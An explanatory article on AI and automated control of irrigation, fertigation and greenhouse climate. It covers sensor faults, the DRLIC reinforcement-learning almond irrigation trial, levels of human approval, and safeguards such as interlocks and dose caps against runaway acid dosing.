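# AI control of irrigation, fertigation and greenhouses: how it can cause harm and how people keep control

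## How automated farm control works and where people fit in

Automated farm control uses sensors and software to run the equipment that waters, feeds and shelters crops. This equipment includes valves, pumps, vents, heaters and dosing injectors, which engineers call actuators because each one changes something physical on command. The first timers and basic controllers for drip irrigation, which feeds water slowly to the roots, date to the 1980s, according to *Smart Irrigation Solutions for Today's Farms* (Elshikha, 2025). A system uses artificial intelligence (AI) when a program trained on data, rather than a timer or a fixed rule, works out how much water to apply or how warm to keep a greenhouse. An error in such a program can waterlog a field or keep a greenhouse's vents shut on a hot day.

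### From sensor to valve

In a tomato field with automated irrigation, a probe converts soil moisture into an electrical signal, and a small radio node sends the reading to a gateway, a device that collects readings from many nodes. The gateway sends them over the internet to a decision-support platform, software that turns farm data into recommendations and, in some settings, sends them to equipment as commands. *Internet of Things-Based Automated Solutions Utilizing Machine Learning* (2024), a review of automated irrigation, describes the platform's usual steps. The platform cleans the data, a trained model predicts what the crop needs, and an optimiser turns the prediction into a schedule within set constraints. The platform sends the schedule as a command to a controller near the pump, which opens the valve. On larger sites the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC),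 a rugged industrial computer that directly switches pumps, valves and fans. A flow meter on the pipe can measure how much water each zone received, which helps a grower find a leak or a blockage.

In closed-loop control, sensor readings determine the next command without a person in between. *Smart Irrigation Technologies and Prospects for Enhancing Water Use Efficiency* (2025) lists it alongside open-loop control, such as a timer that waters at six every morning regardless of soil conditions. Many farms have poor internet connections, so some systems keep a fallback, a simpler behaviour for when the AI, a sensor or the network fails. The 2024 review describes controllers that keep irrigating from local soil readings or a stored schedule when they can't reach the cloud.

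AI can be used at different points in this chain. Some systems only advise. Elshikha, for example, describes drip controllers that combine sensor, weather and image data into an irrigation plan, which the farmer can adjust from a phone.

Other systems change setpoints, the target values that an ordinary controller tries to hold, such as 20 °C or pH 5.8. *Energy-efficient AI-powered Autonomous Greenhouses* (Tran, 2025) describes one such system, made by Koidra, the software company that also wrote the report. At a cucumber grower in Ontario, the AI adjusted climate setpoints every five minutes, while the existing climate computer still controlled the vents and heating. That computer had no interface for other software, so Koidra used programs that read its screen and entered new values as a person would. Koidra had assumed when designing the AI that it would also control lighting and irrigation.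 In early trials, however, the growers ran the lamps themselves, so the AI planned the climate around a lighting schedule they weren't following. Koidra then changed the system to detect settings made by others.

In a direct system, the software itself switches the pump or valve, with no ordinary controller underneath. The 2024 review includes a low-cost design in which readings of soil moisture, humidity and temperature start the pump. A wrong output in such a design goes straight to the hardware unless the builder has added an execution guard, which is fixed code between the AI and the actuator that rejects or trims commands outside set limits.

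### The root-zone water balance

Irrigation software of all these types tracks one quantity, the water that roots can reach. Two terms come up constantly. Evapotranspiration (ET) is the water lost from soil and leaves, given as a depth in millimetres; one millimetre over one square metre is one litre. Field capacity is the amount of water a soil holds after the excess has drained away. Nofziger, in *Water Balance in Root Zone of Soils*, writes the daily account in terms of storage, S:

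S(t+1) = S(t) + rain + irrigation − ET − drainage

Figures from *Soil water availability*, a chapter of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's (FAO) guidance on crop water needs, can illustrate a day's water balance. Tomatoes rooted 0.8 m deep in silt can draw on 136 mm of water when the soil is at field capacity. They begin to suffer once they have used 54 mm of it, which leaves 82 mm. Suppose the field starts the day with 100 mm, 4 mm of rain falls, the controller applies 20 mm and the crop loses 6 mm. The day ends at 100 + 4 + 20 − 6 = 118 mm, which is below field capacity, so nothing drains. If the controller had applied 50 mm, the total would have been 148 mm, and the 12 mm above field capacity would have drained below the roots.

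Drainage wastes both water and the nutrients dissolved in it. The nutrient loss matters most under fertigation, which applies dissolved fertiliser through the irrigation system. Growers check the strength of the mix by its electrical conductivity (EC), a measure of how much salt, mostly fertiliser, is dissolved in the water.

Nofziger's version of the equation ignores runoff, treats drainage as instantaneous and cannot show changes within a day. It suits planning, but it would not reveal a valve that stuck open for two hours until the day's total came in.

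### Sensor faults and prediction errors

A controller relies entirely on data to track field conditions, and that data can be faulty in several ways. *Current Status and Prospects of Research on Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the common faults of farm sensors. Bias is a constant error, so a probe that always reads too dry will make a controller overwater every time. Drift is an error that grows, so a sensor that was accurate in spring may be very inaccurate by August. A stuck reading is a value that no longer changes. Dropout is a missing value, called data loss in *CAFD*, a paper on diagnosing faults by machine learning. *CAFD* traces drift mainly to poor calibration, while a stuck reading can come from the hardware, the battery or the radio link.

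Zou and colleagues consider stuck sensor readings simple to identify. A flat line does stand out in greenhouse air temperature, which changes all day, but soil moisture changes so slowly that a stuck reading may look normal for hours.

Sensor bias is harder to see in a closed loop because the controller keeps the biased reading at the setpoint. If a thermometer reads 2 °C too low in a greenhouse with a setpoint of 20 °C, the controller heats until the thermometer shows 20 °C. The screen then displays the target temperature while the air around the crop is at 22 °C. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) points to the same effect in building heating and ventilation, where a control loop can mask the signs of a fault or shift them elsewhere.

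Sensors that drop out sometimes send false readings instead of none. In Koidra's early testing, disconnected sensors produced abnormally low leaf temperatures, which the control logic could have treated as real. The company added filters to detect and ignore such values, and Tran recommends duplicate sensors for future systems.

Predictions can be wrong even when every sensor is working. The controller in *Mimir* (2026), an irrigation system that uses a language model, caps each day's water at field capacity minus current storage minus expected rain. Suppose storage in the tomato field, which has a field capacity of 136 mm, has fallen to 86 mm and the forecast gives 50 mm of rain. The cap is 136 − 86 − 50 = 0, so the valve stays shut. If the rain does not fall, the crop's use of 6 mm lowers storage to 80 mm by the end of the day, just under the 82 mm at which stress begins. *Mimir* reports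 that its cap prevents over-application but cannot rule out a water deficit when the forecast is wrong. Recalibrating the probes would not prevent this, but an updated forecast or a rule that waters a dry field without waiting for rain would help.

The two problems can also combine, since forecasting models take sensor readings as input. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) separates them by corrupting a model's input with one simulated fault at a time and comparing the forecasts made with and without the fault to the true outcome. Any added error is then due to the sensor fault. The scoring leaves out closed-loop effects, so it does not cover the most important case on a farm, where a bad forecast opens a valve and changes the next sensor reading.

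### Four levels of authority

An AI at the same point in the control chain may or may not need a person's approval before any equipment moves. Koidra's system, for example, had one mode that made recommendations and another that changed setpoints itself. The main possibilities can be grouped into four levels of authority.

| Level | What the software does | What the person sees | What the person can stop |
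|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an amount, dose or setpoint | The recommendation, before anything happens | Everything, because only the person operates the equipment |
| Human approval | Prepares a command and holds it until a person agrees | The proposed command, before it runs | Any proposed command, but not a breakdown that involves no command |
| Human supervision | Acts without asking | Live status, logs and alarms | The rest of an action under way, but not water or acid already in the root zone |
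| Nobody watching | Acts without asking | Logs, if someone opens them later | Nothing in time; only automatic safeguards remain |

Supervision depends on a manual override, which lets a person take over an actuator and stop the software from reversing the change. If the software could still reverse it, a grower might open a vent by hand and find it shut five minutes later.

Scales like this are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. Students at TU Delft worked with Priva, a maker of greenhouse control systems, to write a version for greenhouses, the *Classification Framework for Autonomous Greenhouses*. In its middle levels, the grower first supervises ("hands off"), then serves only as the fallback ("eyes off"), and finally just sets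 goals ("brains off").

Real systems often mix levels. In the automated surface irrigation that Elshikha describes, the grower checks a whole programme on a map and a timeline, then the system opens each gate by radio while the grower follows progress remotely. The grower approves the plan but at most supervises the individual gate movements. If conditions change after that approval, it no longer reflects them.

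Approval also becomes less meaningful with repetition. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which covers AI agents in general, lists as an open problem how to keep users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. At its highest level of autonomy, the user has activity logs and an emergency off switch, but the paper leaves open what should happen after someone presses it. That question is urgent on a farm, where switching off an irrigation pump in a wet field is safe, but switching off a greenhouse controller while the vents are closed leaves them closed. The greenhouse's emergency stop therefore has to trigger a fallback that opens the vents.

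### How quickly harm arrives

How much a person can help at each level depends on how long the crop can wait. Field soil gives the most time. By FAO's figures, onions on loamy sand can use 11 mm of water before stress begins, and tomatoes on silt can use 54 mm. If the soil starts at field capacity and loses 6 mm a day with no rain or irrigation, the onions have about two days and the tomatoes about nine. The damage then builds gradually. In another FAO example, a tomato crop that has already used most of the water it can easily take up crosses the stress threshold on the second day, and by the tenth its water use has fallen from 6 mm to 3.7 mm a day. Overwatering has a faster effect, since FAO's method assumes that any excess drains away the same day.

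Soilless substrate, such as the rockwool slabs common in greenhouses, holds much less water in reserve than soil. *Irrigation control in hydroponics* gives a root zone of 14 litres per square metre in rockwool, against 500 in soil. If the whole slab were water that roots could take up, it would hold 14 mm, enough for a crop using 6 mm a day to last little more than two days. A real slab holds less because part of it is fibre and air. Plants in pots can last longer, and a well-watered one may take as long as a week or two to wilt, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division.

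Other systems, at the opposite extreme, have almost no substrate. In the nutrient film technique, a thin stream of solution runs past bare roots, and Oregon State University Extension warns that a pump or power failure can cause immediate wilting. SARE (2022), a guide to hydroponic leafy greens, gives a milder warning about nutrient film, which is that a long interruption will cause harm, but it says that plants whose roots hang in mist can wilt at once. Both sources are practical advice to growers, and neither gives the time to wilting in minutes.

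Greenhouse air can become dangerously hot within an hour. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) models the air's warming rate as the difference between the heat coming in and the heat escaping, divided by the greenhouse's heat capacity. *Reinforcement Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Greenhouse Climate Control* (2024) lists a heat capacity of 30,000 joules per square metre per degree and a loss through the cover of 6.1 watts per square metre per degree. With these values, if the sun adds 150 watts per square metre of floor, the vents are shut, and the air starts at the outdoor temperature, the air warms by 0.3 °C in the first minute and about 13 °C in the first hour.

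Measured temperature rises are of a similar size. Greenhouse Grower's *Five Things To Consider Before Purchasing A Greenhouse Alarm* cites H.C. Wien of Cornell University, who recorded rises of up to 20 °F (11 °C) in an hour in an unheated plastic tunnel in May. Cooling equipment also has to work constantly in summer. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, gives one complete air change per minute as the accepted minimum. In New Zealand, Grower2Grower's *Crop Fries and Dies* (2018) reported a vent failure that destroyed a tomato crop three weeks before picking. The writer did not know how long the vents had been closed, but thought an alarm would help only if someone was close by.

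A dosing line injects fertiliser or acid into irrigation water, and how quickly a fault harms the plants depends on how wrong the mix is. The plants are exposed from the next watering. UF/IFAS suggests giving each slab about 150 ml per watering and advises growers to compare the electrical conductivity (EC) of the solution going in with that of the solution draining out. This check helps catch slow salt build-up, but a bad dose has already passed the roots by the time it shows up in the drainage.

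A person can protect the crop only if they can notice a fault, reach the equipment and correct the problem before the crop is damaged. In field soil, advice and approval can both work, because a grower who looks once a day usually gets several chances to catch a missed irrigation. A dosing line exposes the crop too soon after a command for a person to step in. A person can approve the recipe in advance, but only an automatic safeguard can stop a bad batch before it reaches the roots. One such safeguard is an interlock, a hardware or simple logic link that stops one device when another is off or out of range, whatever the software commands.

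A grower can approve the day's setpoints for greenhouse air but not every vent movement, and approving setpoints doesn't help if a vent jams. Supervision can catch the jam if the alarm works and someone is nearby. At Priva's "eyes off" level, the grower is the fallback but isn't watching the system. In the sunny greenhouse described above, the air will have warmed by more than 7 °C by the time a grower half an hour away arrives, even if the alarm goes off as soon as the vents fail.

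## An irrigation controller trained by reinforcement learning in an almond orchard

DRLIC (deep reinforcement learning for irrigation control) decides each night how long to run the sprinklers under almond trees. Xianzhong Ding and Wan Du developed it at the University of California, Merced. *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding, 2023) describes the design and a 15-day test on real trees. Ding and Du (2024) give a fuller account in a journal article with the same title. Their earlier conference paper, *DRLIC*, also reports the test.

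Orchards usually automate irrigation with one of two simple rules. An evapotranspiration-based (ET-based) controller looks up how much water the soil and trees lost the day before and replaces it. A sensor-based controller starts watering when soil moisture falls to a lower threshold and stops at an upper one. Ding objects that both respond to past losses, so a hot or windy day can dry the soil too far before the next irrigation.

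### State, action and reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each result and adjusts its choices to raise its total score. Nobody tells it the correct amount of water for a given night. Its designers decide what information it receives (the state), what it can do (the action) and how to score the result (the reward).

DRLIC's state combines the soil moisture under each tree with today's weather, tomorrow's forecast and the date. A neural network turns this state into an action, which is a depth of water for each sprinkler. The software trims that depth to what the irrigation system can deliver, then divides it by the sprinkler's rate of about 0.46 mm a minute to get a run time. It rounds the run time up to the next multiple of 15 minutes, which can add almost 7 mm, more than the 3 to 5 mm of evapotranspiration that Ding gives for an orchard tree.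 Watering starts at 11 pm because less water evaporates at night.

The reward depends on how much water the top 600 mm of soil holds the following night. For the loam in the test, field capacity is about 180 mm. Ding sets a dry limit of 120 mm, halfway between field capacity and the point where plants can no longer draw enough water. Each tree's score is a penalty, so the best possible result is zero.

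| Soil water the next night | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Above 180 mm | 3 for each millimetre above 180, plus 8 for each millimetre applied |
| Between 120 and 180 mm | 3 for each millimetre applied |
| Below 120 mm | 10 for each millimetre below 120, plus 1 for each millimetre applied |

Within the healthy range, using less water always reduces the penalty, so training pushes the controller to keep the soil close to the dry limit. Taken literally, the published weights even favor letting the soil fall slightly below that limit. If the controller applies 10 mm, the penalty is 30 when the soil ends the next day just above the limit, but only 20 when it ends 1 mm below. The scoring includes no safety margin for the trees, so keeping the soil from getting too dry depends on a separate safety check.

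### Training in a simulator

Trial and error in a real orchard would be far too slow. At one decision a day, Ding estimates that training would take 384 years. DRLIC learned instead in a simulator, which Ding and Du fitted to two months of soil-moisture readings from the test beds and checked against two more weeks. It predicts the next night's soil water, V, from the current amount, irrigation A, rain P and evapotranspiration E:

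V(t+1) = c₁V(t) + c₂(A + P) + c₃E + b

For one tree, the fitted values are c₁ = 0.973, c₂ = 0.288, c₃ = −0.103 and b = 0.003 inches. A millimetre of irrigation adds a full millimetre to the soil in Nofziger's water balance but only 0.29 mm in this model, perhaps because some of the water drains, evaporates or lands away from the probes. The model explains 98% of the variation in the readings, but predicting no change from the previous day would probably also fit well, because soil moisture changes so little overnight.

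The simulation used weather records from 2010 to 2020, with nine years for training and one for testing. Training ran through 1,000 simulated periods of 30 days and took about four hours on a desktop computer. The weather was varied, but the soil model came from two months of data from two small beds. A grower with a different orchard would have to collect irrigation data there under an existing controller, then fit a new soil model and retrain the reinforcement learning controller.

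### The 15-day test

The test took place in two raised beds of orchard loam, not in a working orchard. The installation measured 2.9 by 1.6 m and held six young almond trees about 2 m tall. Each tree had its own sprinkler and two soil-moisture sensors at different depths. DRLIC watered two trees, an ET-based controller watered two and a sensor-based controller watered two. The server sent each night's schedule straight to the valves, with no step for a person to approve it.

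DRLIC used 9.52% less water than the ET-based controller and 3.79% less than the sensor-based one. Soil moisture stayed above the dry limit throughout for the trees watered by DRLIC and the ET-based controller. For the trees watered by the sensor-based controller, it was below the limit for 18 hours at a time on four days, because when a reading was just above the threshold one night, the controller did not water before the next night. Ding reports no damage to the DRLIC trees, but measured tree health by soil moisture, not growth or yield.

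With two trees per method, ordinary differences between trees or patches of soil could account for savings of this size. Ding and Du also calculated water use from sprinkler run times instead of metering it. A controller that lets the soil dry towards the limit saves water once, by using up what the soil already holds, and 15 days is too short to tell that from a lasting saving. A simulated season from March to October gave similar savings, 10.21% and 3.93%, but it relied on the same fitted soil model. Water use is also a poor measure on its own because, as *Mimir* points out, a controller that never watered would use the least.

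### The safety check

No set of past weather covers everything a controller will meet, so DRLIC checks each decision before a sprinkler opens:

1. The neural network proposes an amount of water for each tree.
2. The soil model from the simulator predicts how much water the soil will hold the next night.
3. The software compares the prediction with the dry limit.
4. If the soil would stay above the limit, the proposed amount goes to the valves.
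5. If it would not, the ET-based rule sets that night's amount, and the neural network takes over again the next night.

Suppose the soil holds 123 mm, the forecast is for 5 mm of ET and no rain, and the network proposes no irrigation. The model predicts about 119 mm, just under the limit, so the check fails. If the trees also lost 5 mm the day before, the ET rule applies 5 mm, which raises the prediction to just under 121 mm.

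In the field test, the ET rule took over on days 2 and 14, when wind speeds averaged 7.2 and 11.9 miles per hour, compared with 2.8 on the other days. In the simulated season, the soil spent 21 days below the dry limit without the check and none with it. Ding attributes the 21 days to weather unlike the training data, though the lack of a margin in the scoring may also have contributed. The simulation used the same model to approve each action and to calculate its effect, which makes the perfect result with the check less surprising. The model's predictions won't match real soil so exactly.

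The check compares the prediction only with the dry limit, so it catches a network that proposes too little water but not one that proposes too much, although Ding names both as dangers. The published formula also adds up the differences for all the trees, so a tree 15 mm above the limit could mask one that is 10 mm below it.

The check can also miss equipment faults. The soil model assumes that the water in the command reaches the tree, so a blocked sprinkler doesn't affect the prediction until the moisture readings fall. DRLIC's valves need a short electrical pulse to open or close, so a valve that loses power while open stays open. Ding and Du protect against this with a battery and a solar panel at each valve.

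Sensor errors are a more basic weakness, because the network and the safety check both take their readings from the same probes.

### What a biased probe does

DRLIC's probes have a rated accuracy of ±3%. If one reads 0.03 m³/m³ too dry, it misses 0.03 m³ of water in every cubic metre of soil. Over a 600 mm root zone, that is 0.03 × 600 = 18 mm of water, or 180 m³ per hectare.

The harm depends on the irrigation rule. One rule might refill the soil to its field capacity of 180 mm every night, for a crop that uses 6 mm a day. By evening the soil holds 174 mm, but the probe's reading corresponds to 156 mm. The rule applies 24 mm, the soil reaches 198 mm, and the 18 mm above field capacity drains away. The next evening the soil is back at 174 mm and the cycle repeats. After ten days, 1,800 m³ per hectare has drained below the roots, three times as much as the crop has used. If the draining water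 carried 20 mg of fertiliser nitrogen per litre, the loss would be 3.6 kg per hectare each day.

The same error would waste much less water under DRLIC, which keeps the soil near the dry limit. When the reading is 120 mm, the soil holds 138 mm, still well below field capacity. The extra 18 mm mostly stays in the root zone, and the controller doesn't have to add it again every night.

A probe stuck at a dry reading is worse than one with a constant error because its reading never responds to water. After 20 mm of rain, a probe with a constant error still registers the change, and the controller applies less. If the probe is stuck, a sensor-based controller keeps watering because the reading never reaches the upper threshold. At the rate of DRLIC's sprinklers, eight hours would deliver about 220 mm, more than the whole root zone holds at field capacity. A maximum run time would limit the damage.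 In DRLIC, a reading stuck far below the dry limit would probably trigger the fallback every night. That would help because the fallback's ET rule uses a weather station instead of the probes.

A probe that reads too wet leaves the crop short of water, and DRLIC has little protection against this. Suppose the probe shows 128 mm when the soil holds 110 mm, already 10 mm below the limit. If the network proposes no water and the day's ET is 5 mm, the soil model predicts about 124 mm and the check passes. The shortage can last until someone recalibrates the probe, though it doesn't build up day after day as the drainage losses do.

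### How accurate soil sensors are

An error of 0.03 m³/m³ is modest for a field measurement. *Field Performance and Calibration Strategies for Low-Cost Capacitive Soil Moisture Sensors* (Strypsteen, Persson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in Sweden and Ukraine of probes that cost about a euro each. *Temperature-Corrected Calibration of GS3 and TEROS-12 Soil Water Content Sensors* (Nasta, Coccia and colleagues, 2024) reports laboratory tests of two professional models in clay and loam. The table gives the sensors' root-mean-square errors, which measure the typical size of an error, and what each would mean over 600 mm of soil.

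| Study | Calibration | Typical error (m³/m³) | Over 600 mm of soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strypsteen and colleagues, cheap probes in the field | In the laboratory | 0.055–0.191 | 33–115 mm |
| Same | One reference measurement in the field | 0.006–0.078 | 4–47 mm |
| Same | Full calibration in the field | 0.005–0.036 | 3–22 mm |
| Nasta and colleagues, professional probes | Factory settings | 0.046–0.110 | 28–66 mm |
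| Same | Adjusted for soil type and temperature | 0.007–0.033 | 4–20 mm |

DRLIC's two limits are only 60 mm apart, so a badly calibrated probe could put the soil on the wrong side of either one. Local calibration doesn't always solve the problem. *Calibration of Low-Cost Capacitive Soil Moisture Sensors for Irrigation Management Applications* found errors of 4.5 to 4.9 percentage points in silty loam, even with probes calibrated for that soil. Strypsteen and colleagues also found that cheap probes lose sensitivity above about 25% water. The loam in DRLIC's beds holds 30% at field capacity, so a cheap probe there would be least reliable just where overwatering begins. The two sensors account for $250 of the $295 cost of each DRLIC node, and Ding and Du expect very large systems to need cheaper, less accurate ones.

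These figures combine constant bias with random scatter, and the scatter partly averages out. *IoT-Based Precision Irrigation System Featuring Multi-Sensor Monitoring and Scheduled Automated Water-Control Gates*, a study in rice plots, separates the two. Its probes had a typical error of 0.027 but an average bias of only 0.01, or 6 mm over the same depth.

Installing several probes helps with some faults. The system in *An Embedded Industrial Irrigation System with Weather-Integrated Intelligent Scheduling* (2026) based watering on the median reading of four probes, so one stuck probe would have had little effect. However, the probes' average readings differed by up to 2.7 percentage points, which the paper describes as normal variation within the soil. A bias of 0.03 (3 percentage points) in one probe would be hard to distinguish from that variation, and the median offers no protection if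 all four probes share a calibration error.

Another approach is to choose thresholds without needing to know the true moisture level. Orihuela, Pacheco and colleagues did this on a strawberry farm in Paraguay (*Deployment of a smart irrigation control system with capacity-based moisture sensors*, 2024). They recorded the probes' readings for about a week while an experienced farmer irrigated by hand, then used the range of those readings as the controller's initial thresholds. A constant bias cancels out because it shifts the thresholds and later readings equally, but drift can still cause errors because it changes the readings after the thresholds are set.

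### Damage from too much and too little water

Soil that stays above field capacity holds less air, so roots take up water and nutrients poorly and can eventually rot. Milder overwatering can reduce fruit quality. *Precision and Automated Irrigation Technological for Optimal Water Use* (Gorthi, Bhalekar and colleagues, 2025) compared two blocks of a commercial apple orchard in Washington State during 2024. In one, software scheduled irrigation from soil, weather and satellite data and kept the soil at 50 to 75% of its available water. In the other, the soil regularly returned to field capacity. That second block received 401 mm of water between July and mid-October, compared with 210 mm in the software-scheduled block, and 45% of its fruit had defects, compared with 16%.

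The wetter block produced larger apples, averaging 318 g against 280 g. Its cooling system also differed, which may explain part of the gap in sunburn. The watering more plausibly explains green spot, which affected 23% of fruit in the wetter block and 6% in the other. Gorthi and colleagues suggest that heavy irrigation caused it by making the trees grow too vigorously. They report a water saving of 52.4%, but by their own figures the drier block used 52.4% as much water as the wetter one, which is a saving of about 48%.

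Too little water can turn almond trees brown or even kill them, but a short spell below DRLIC's dry limit is unlikely to do so. In *How much stress can an almond tree take without irrigation?*, Ken Shackel told RFD-TV that starting irrigation more than a month later than usual had not reduced yields in trials at two sites, one lasting six years and the other three. Waiting too long, however, can leave the trees without enough water to get through harvest. A probe that reads too wet all season is therefore a bigger threat than the 18-hour dry spells in Ding's test.

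Reducing excess water can also coincide with a better crop. *AI optimized fertilization and irrigation improve wheat yield and quality* reports a trial in which the AI treatment used 12.5% less water and produced 8.5% more grain than a fixed calendar. The AI treatment also changed the fertiliser, so the extra grain may not have come from better watering.

### Recent field trials and who approves the water

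In several trials published in 2025 and 2026, software started irrigation without a person's approval. The 2026 system with four probes irrigated radishes automatically, but the trial recorded only three irrigations and had no comparison plot. *Development of a Smart Autonomous Irrigation System Using Iot and AI* (2025) describes a small system for potted plants that opens valves when a model predicts dry soil. The user sets the moisture thresholds in a phone app but doesn't approve each watering.

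Larger systems can let a person review a plan. Washington State University's *Irrigation & Heat Stress Automation* describes irrigation in the software-scheduled block of the Washington orchard as completely automated. The software produced a weekly schedule, which users could test in a web interface before sending it to the controller, so any approval covered the week's plan rather than each irrigation. In the wetter block, the manager used soil readings and knowledge of the site to set the weekly schedule, and a controller carried it out.

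*Operational machine learning for park-scale irrigation to support urban cooling* (2025) covers a city park with about 200 sprinkler stations. The machine-learning system sends proposed overnight run times to the park's existing controller and logs the ones accepted. That controller must work within limits unrelated to soil, including public access, water pressure and event closures.

Du's team has also prepared a follow-up to DRLIC in an almond orchard in Parlier, California. UC Merced's *AI-Powered Irrigation System Offers Opportunities for Communications as well as Farming* (2025) describes one plot under AI control and another under conventional irrigation. An algorithm decides whether to open each sprinkler and for how long. The system was due to start in spring 2026, and the team planned to compare both water use and production. The first test did not compare production.

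The strawberry trial in Paraguay used a simple threshold rule instead of AI, but it shows problems a controller must handle on a working farm. It ran for 67 days in 2022 without anyone approving individual irrigations. Of 50 automatic commands to start watering, 9 could not be completed until low water pressure recovered. The valve had opened as instructed, and only the flow meter and soil readings showed that too little water was getting through. The system also had no working connection about 10% of the time. If the connection failed while the valve was open, the software could not close the valve, and there was no daily limit on the volume of water. The farmer could still take over the pump with a selector switch on site.

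## Fertigation and acid dosing: sensor failure, interlocks and the responsible person

A biased soil probe under an almond tree takes days to cause damage, but one in a fertigation unit changes the chemistry of the next watering. Many growers add a strong acid as well as fertiliser, because bicarbonate in well water can keep the pH too high for crops to take up iron and some other nutrients. Automatic dosing is older than AI in farming, and most of its safeguards come from ordinary engineering and pesticide law.

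### How a fertigation unit mixes the feed

Fertiliser reaches the unit as concentrated stock solutions, often 100 times the final strength. Growers keep these in at least two tanks, because calcium in one would form solids if it mixed with the sulphate and phosphate in the other. Another tank holds acid. Pumps or suction valves add a little from each tank to the passing water.

Greenhouse Management's *Fertigation in Greenhouse Production* contrasts two ways of controlling the dose. Simple water-driven injectors dose at a ratio that the control system cannot adjust. Electric pumps can change their output while probes in the pipe measure EC and pH. If EC is below its setpoint, the controller adds more stock solution, and if pH is above its setpoint, it adds more acid. A controller from the equipment maker Hanna Instruments lets the grower choose the proportions of up to four fertilisers, while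 the EC setpoint governs the total. It raises an alarm when it has a problem controlling EC or pH.

Whether an AI chooses the setpoints or runs the pumps directly, the system depends on the same two kinds of probe.

### How the probes go wrong

The glass bulb in a pH probe produces a voltage. At 25 °C a new bulb gives about 0 millivolts (mV) at pH 7 and 59 mV more for each pH unit below that. The voltage per unit falls as the glass ages. If it has dropped to 50 mV and nobody has recalibrated the meter, water at pH 5.8 produces 60 mV instead of 71, and the screen shows 6.0. This error always pulls the reading towards 7. Most crops get slightly acidic water, so an ageing probe tends to read too high and the controller adds too much acid.

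A cracked bulb or a short circuit in the cable can also give about 0 mV, which the meter shows as pH 7. The controller then adds acid in response to the false reading.

Algae and scale on the glass of a pH probe slow its response, so dosing continues after the water has reached the target pH. Calibration can also cause errors. Technicians calibrate the probe in solutions of known pH, and if a solution labelled 7.0 has deteriorated to 6.7, later readings will be about 0.3 too high.

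EC probes measure how easily current passes through the water. Scale on the electrodes can lower the reading, so the controller adds too much fertiliser. If the probe reads 10% low and the setpoint is 2.0 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm), the controller holds the feed at about 2.2 mS/cm.

### A runaway acid dose

The following example is a calculation, not a real accident. The water has an alkalinity of 2 milliequivalents per litre (meq/L), so each litre can neutralise 2 meq of strong acid. Reaching the pH setpoint of 5.8 takes about 1.5 meq/L of acid and leaves 0.5 meq/L of bicarbonate in the water. The acid pump would deliver 3 meq/L if it ran non-stop, so it normally runs about half the time.

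At the start of a watering, the controller raises the acid dose by 0.1 meq/L every ten seconds until the pH reaches its setpoint. The probe sticks at 6.5 while the pH is still falling towards the setpoint.

| Time since the probe stuck | Acid dose (meq/L) | pH on the screen | Actual pH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0.8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 70 seconds | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 seconds | 1.8 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
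| 120 seconds | 2.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 170 seconds | 2.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 220 seconds | 3.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 |

With a working probe, the dose would have stopped rising after 70 seconds. Instead it reaches 3 meq/L, of which the water neutralises 2. The remaining 1 meq/L is 0.001 moles of hydrogen ions per litre, and −log₁₀(0.001) = 3. The pH falls slowly while bicarbonate remains, then collapses once it runs out. Twice the correct dose therefore makes the water more than 600 times as acidic as intended. (The figures assume that the carbon dioxide released by the reaction stays dissolved, and they ignore a small buffering effect from the fertiliser.)

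The other readings would not help much. If the acid is nitric, the unneutralised part adds roughly 0.4 mS/cm to the EC. The controller would cut the fertiliser to compensate, so the screen would show a normal EC while the plants received acidic water with too little fertiliser. An alarm for missing the pH setpoint might sound, but it would indicate that the pH was too high, so a grower who trusted it might check whether the acid tank was empty.

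There is also very little time. A dripper running at 2 litres an hour takes four and a half minutes to deliver the 150 ml that UF/IFAS suggests for a slab, while the dose in this example reaches its maximum in less than four minutes.

### Four ways to stop it

Each of these safeguards would have acted before the water became dangerously acidic.

| Safeguard | Rule in this example | Acts after | Actual pH at that point |
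|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-of-change check | Stop the acid if the dose rises by 0.5 meq/L and the reading moves by less than 0.1 | 50 seconds | 6.0 |
| Second probe | Stop the acid if the two readings differ by more than 0.5 | 60 seconds | 5.9 |
| Dose cap per litre | Never add more than 1.8 meq/L | 100 seconds | 5.4 |
| Pump time limit | Never run the acid pump for more than 6 seconds in every 10 | 100 seconds | 5.4 |

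A rate-of-change check that looks only for sudden jumps would miss a stuck reading. To catch one, the check has to compare the reading with the acid dose, allowing for the time the acid takes to reach the probe. It still would not catch a constant bias, because a biased probe responds normally to acid.

The second probe helps only if the controller compares the two readings. If the controller averaged them while the faulty probe read 6.5, it would add acid until the average reached 5.8, leaving the water at pH 5.1. Comparing two probes does not show which one is wrong, but stopping the acid is reasonable either way, because one watering at the water's natural pH is much less harmful than one at pH 3. The specification for *Series 10,000 Fertigation Systems*, a commercial range, lists inputs for two pH electrodes and three EC probes, along with redundancy monitoring. As with soil probes, comparing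 readings would not reveal a calibration error shared by all the probes.

The dose cap does not rely on a pH probe, so it limits the damage from a biased probe as well as a stuck one. However, someone has to know the water's alkalinity to set the cap correctly. If the grower switches to stored rainwater with an alkalinity of 0.5 meq/L, an acid dose of 1.8 meq/L leaves 1.3 meq/L unneutralised and the pH falls to 2.9. The cap therefore has to change with the water source, but it belongs in a separate execution guard or in the hardware so that the AI cannot raise it.

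A simple timer can limit how long the acid pump runs, but it doesn't account for water flow. If a clogged filter halves the flow, running the pump for six seconds in every ten delivers 3.6 meq/L instead of 1.8, and the pH drops to 2.8. A limit on continuous running time would be weaker still, because in this example the pump runs continuously only once the dose has reached 3 meq/L.

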